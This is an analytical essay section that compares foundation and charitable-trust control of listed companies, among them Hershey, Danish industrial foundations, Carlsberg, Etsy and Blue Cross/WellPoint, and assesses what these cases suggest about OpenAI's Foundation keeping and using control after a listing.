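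People in the town of Hershey protested, fearing for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to the court that supervises charitable trusts and argued that a sale would harm the community. On 4 September, about six weeks after the plan became public, the court temporarily blocked it. The chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered $12.5 billion, but on 17 September the trust's board voted 10 to 7 to reject the bids.

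An attorney general therefore stopped a charity from giving up control of a major listed company. Fisher had no special agreement with the trust and did not need to win a full trial. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has comparable general powers and also has a contract, so this case is better evidence for the force of the 2025 agreements than anything in their wording.

The Hershey trust, which supports a school, had good reason to diversify, though, and the sale would have raised a great deal of money for the school's pupils. Fisher was also running for governor that year, and local jobs were a popular cause. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) used an event study, which compares a share's movement after a piece of news with what the wider market would predict. Hershey's shares beat that prediction by more than 25% on news of the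 sale and fell short of it by nearly 12% when the trust gave up. By their estimate, blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion in total, including roughly $850 million for the trust.

A California attorney general could likewise defend interests other than OpenAI's mission. Bonta's agreement requires notice if OpenAI moves its headquarters out of the state, which has more to do with jobs and jurisdiction than with safe AGI. If the Foundation proposed to give up its Class N shares for $100 billion in medical research, an attorney general might block the deal because it was bad for humanity, or approve it because the hospitals it funded were popular with Californians.

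Hershey's trust has kept its control ever since. In 2007, unhappy with the company's results, it replaced most of the directors, and in 2016 Hershey rejected a $23 billion offer from the snack maker Mondelez. The trust's interest in Hershey is mainly financial, since the school does not depend on what kind of chocolate the company makes. Its record therefore shows that a charity can keep control of a company, but not that it will use that control to make the company behave better.

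### Research on Danish foundation-owned companies

Two famous companies are weak evidence, but Denmark has enough foundation-owned businesses for researchers to compare them with others. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Thomsen and Rose, 2004) compared listed Danish companies and found that those with foundation owners performed at least as well as the rest. Economists had once expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because a foundation has no owners who get richer when it supervises a company well.

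*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared the time horizons of Danish companies owned by foundations with those of Danish companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundations were very stable owners, and their companies borrowed less, replaced managers less often and survived longer. The foundation-owned companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

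Selection explains some of this. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so foundations start out with better companies than average. It is also easier to be patient when the business is profitable. The typical Danish foundation never had to oversee a company like OpenAI, which loses money, relies on investors' patience, and expects to need more capital within a few years.

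*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) followed 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured how separate each company was from its foundation, for example whether different people ran the two. Companies that were more separate from their foundations performed better. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that this is because separate foundation directors judge the company as an owner would, instead of defending decisions they made themselves.

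By this measure, OpenAI was wrong to put nearly the same people on both boards. The study measured financial performance, so it does not prove that separate boards would make AI safer. But the explanation should apply at least as strongly to safety, because directors who approved a model's release schedule are poorly placed to judge whether it was reckless, and they cannot learn that from the share price.

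Danish foundations have also had to balance keeping control with raising capital. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the brewer Carlsberg, long had to own a majority of the company's shares. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter to require only a quarter of the capital and a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg sold new shares to help pay for a large acquisition. The foundation kept control but accepted a smaller financial stake, as OpenAI's Foundation has already done and would do again in a listing.

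### Listed public benefit corporations

In 2017, the education company Laureate became the first public benefit corporation to list. Until Anthropic listed, the largest was Veeva, which makes software for drug companies. It was worth about $40 billion, less than a thirtieth of Anthropic's value at the offering price.

In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) examined the public benefits that the most economically important public benefit corporations had written into their certificates of incorporation. They found most of them too vague to constrain directors or support a lawsuit. They also pointed out that stockholders hold the power in a public benefit corporation, as in any other company. If stockholders elect the directors and are the only ones who can sue them, they will largely decide what the public benefit means.

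OpenAI's mission is vague too, but its stockholders do not elect the directors, and the company has a firm rule for safety that ordinary public benefit corporations lack. The research is therefore most relevant to what would remain if the Foundation gave up Class N. OpenAI Group would still be a public benefit corporation with an inspiring purpose, but that would do very little to protect the mission. Since 2020, Delaware has let a company drop public benefit status by an ordinary majority vote of its stockholders.

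Most investors seem to regard the public benefit corporation as a harmless form and to follow management's recommendation on whether to adopt it. In 2021, more than 99% of the votes cast at Veeva favored becoming one. That year activists proposed the same change at several other large companies against management's advice, and usually got less than 5% of the vote.

Share prices are even less informative. Many of these companies listed during the boom of 2020 and 2021 and then fell with the rest of the market. AppHarvest, an indoor farming company, went bankrupt in 2023, while the egg producer Vital Farms traded at about twice its offering price five years after it listed. Their legal form explains neither result. There are still too few of these companies, in businesses that are too different, to tell whether the form raises or lowers a company's value.

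### Etsy gives up its certification

Etsy was a certified B Corp when it listed in April 2015. The nonprofit B Lab gives this label to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy was not a public benefit corporation, and would have had to become one by the end of 2017 to keep the label.

By the spring of 2017, Etsy's shares had fallen about a third below the offering price of $16. Black-and-White Capital, an investment firm that owned about 2% of the company, publicly demanded that it cut costs. Larger investment firms also bought shares. Etsy replaced its chief executive in May and eliminated more than a fifth of its jobs that year. In November it announced that it would not change its legal form and would let the certification lapse. By 2021 its shares had risen more than tenfold, helped by the pandemic.

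Etsy said that changing its legal form would be complicated, which was a fair concern for a listed company at the time. Investors had not specifically asked Etsy to drop the certification. But the new managers were there because the old strategy had disappointed investors, and they had little reason to spend effort on a promise their predecessors had made. They kept only the social commitments they believed were good for the business, and in 2019 Etsy began to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

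The most important difference between OpenAI and Etsy is that investors could have voted out Etsy's directors. An activist with 2% of OpenAI Group could not make a comparable threat. But some of OpenAI's promises are about as easy to abandon as Etsy's certification was. These include the promise in the OpenAI Charter to stop competing with a safer project, and the level of funding for long-term safety research. Etsy abandoned its certification two and a half years after listing, when its shares had disappointed investors and new managers had taken over. OpenAI's voluntary promises would be most at risk in similar conditions, and the Foundation would have to decide whether to defend them.

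### Whether OpenAI would be the first charity to do this

According to Aguilar and Bracy, no American charity covered by section 501(c)(3) of the tax code has ever listed a company it controls, so OpenAI's nonprofit would be the first. If that is true, investors and regulators have no precedent to rely on, but the claim needs some qualification.

Hershey sold shares to the public in 1927, nine years after a charitable trust received a controlling stake in the company. The trust was a charity in the ordinary sense. The only reason Hershey does not count as an earlier listing of a company controlled by a 501(c)(3) organization is that Congress did not create section 501(c)(3) until 1954.

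In a more recent case, the nonprofit health insurer Blue Cross of California sold about 20% of a subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, to the public in January 1993 and kept the rest. Blue Cross was a California nonprofit, though not a 501(c)(3) charity, and the state insisted that the public should benefit from its assets. By 1996 WellPoint had become independent of Blue Cross, and the value of the nonprofit's stake was going to the two foundations that Eyes on OpenAI cites as a model.

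In 1956 the Ford Foundation sold more than $600 million of Ford Motor stock to the public in what was then the largest offering ever. The foundation owned most of the company, but its shares had no votes and the Ford family was in control, so the sale is not a third precedent.

The claim may be correct as Aguilar and Bracy worded it, but proving it would require a search of every listing since 1954, and no one has published such a search. The broader claim that no American charity has taken a company it controls public is false, because Hershey's trust did so. OpenAI's listing does seem to be new in that the controlling charity may have to withhold the company's products for the public's sake, a duty that did not arise with chocolate or health insurance.

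Of the two real precedents, Hershey's trust still has control after almost a century, while Blue Cross gave it up within about three years. Officials in the Blue Cross case accepted money for charity in place of control. OpenAI's board proposed the same exchange in December 2024.

### Whether controlling foundations keep control and what they use it for

Foundations that want to keep control of a listed company can usually do so. Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Hershey have all raised money from investors or survived takeover interest while a foundation held most of the votes, and buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted even less influence without an obvious discount. These examples are partly skewed toward foundations that kept control. Many American foundations sold their controlling stakes after Congress restricted such holdings in 1969, and few people remember them as examples of foundation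 control. In the cases here, control changed hands, or nearly did, when the charity's own board decided to sell, as at Hershey and Blue Cross. Outside investors never forced a change of control.

This suggests that the Foundation's directors and the officials who supervise them are the people most likely to end its control of OpenAI. They could be tempted to sell after a steep fall in the share price, to avoid losing more, or after a steep rise, to do good with the money.

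The record on how foundations use their control is less favorable to the mission. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced a board over commercial performance, and so did Hershey's trust in 2007. None of the foundations here is known to have forced its listed company to give up a large profit for the public's benefit. But their missions seldom required such a sacrifice, and a foundation could have quietly discouraged a harmful product without the public knowing. OpenAI's safety committee had also formally requested two delays by May 2026, so the Foundation has already interfered with its company's products more than these cases would suggest.

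The comparisons suggest that OpenAI's Foundation would probably still control the company ten years after a listing, and that its patience would help the mission whenever safety and long-term profit call for the same decisions. They give much less reason to expect the Foundation to overrule the company when safety and long-term profit conflict. Foundations have mostly done what their founding documents and finances encouraged, and at OpenAI the documents and finances encourage different things.
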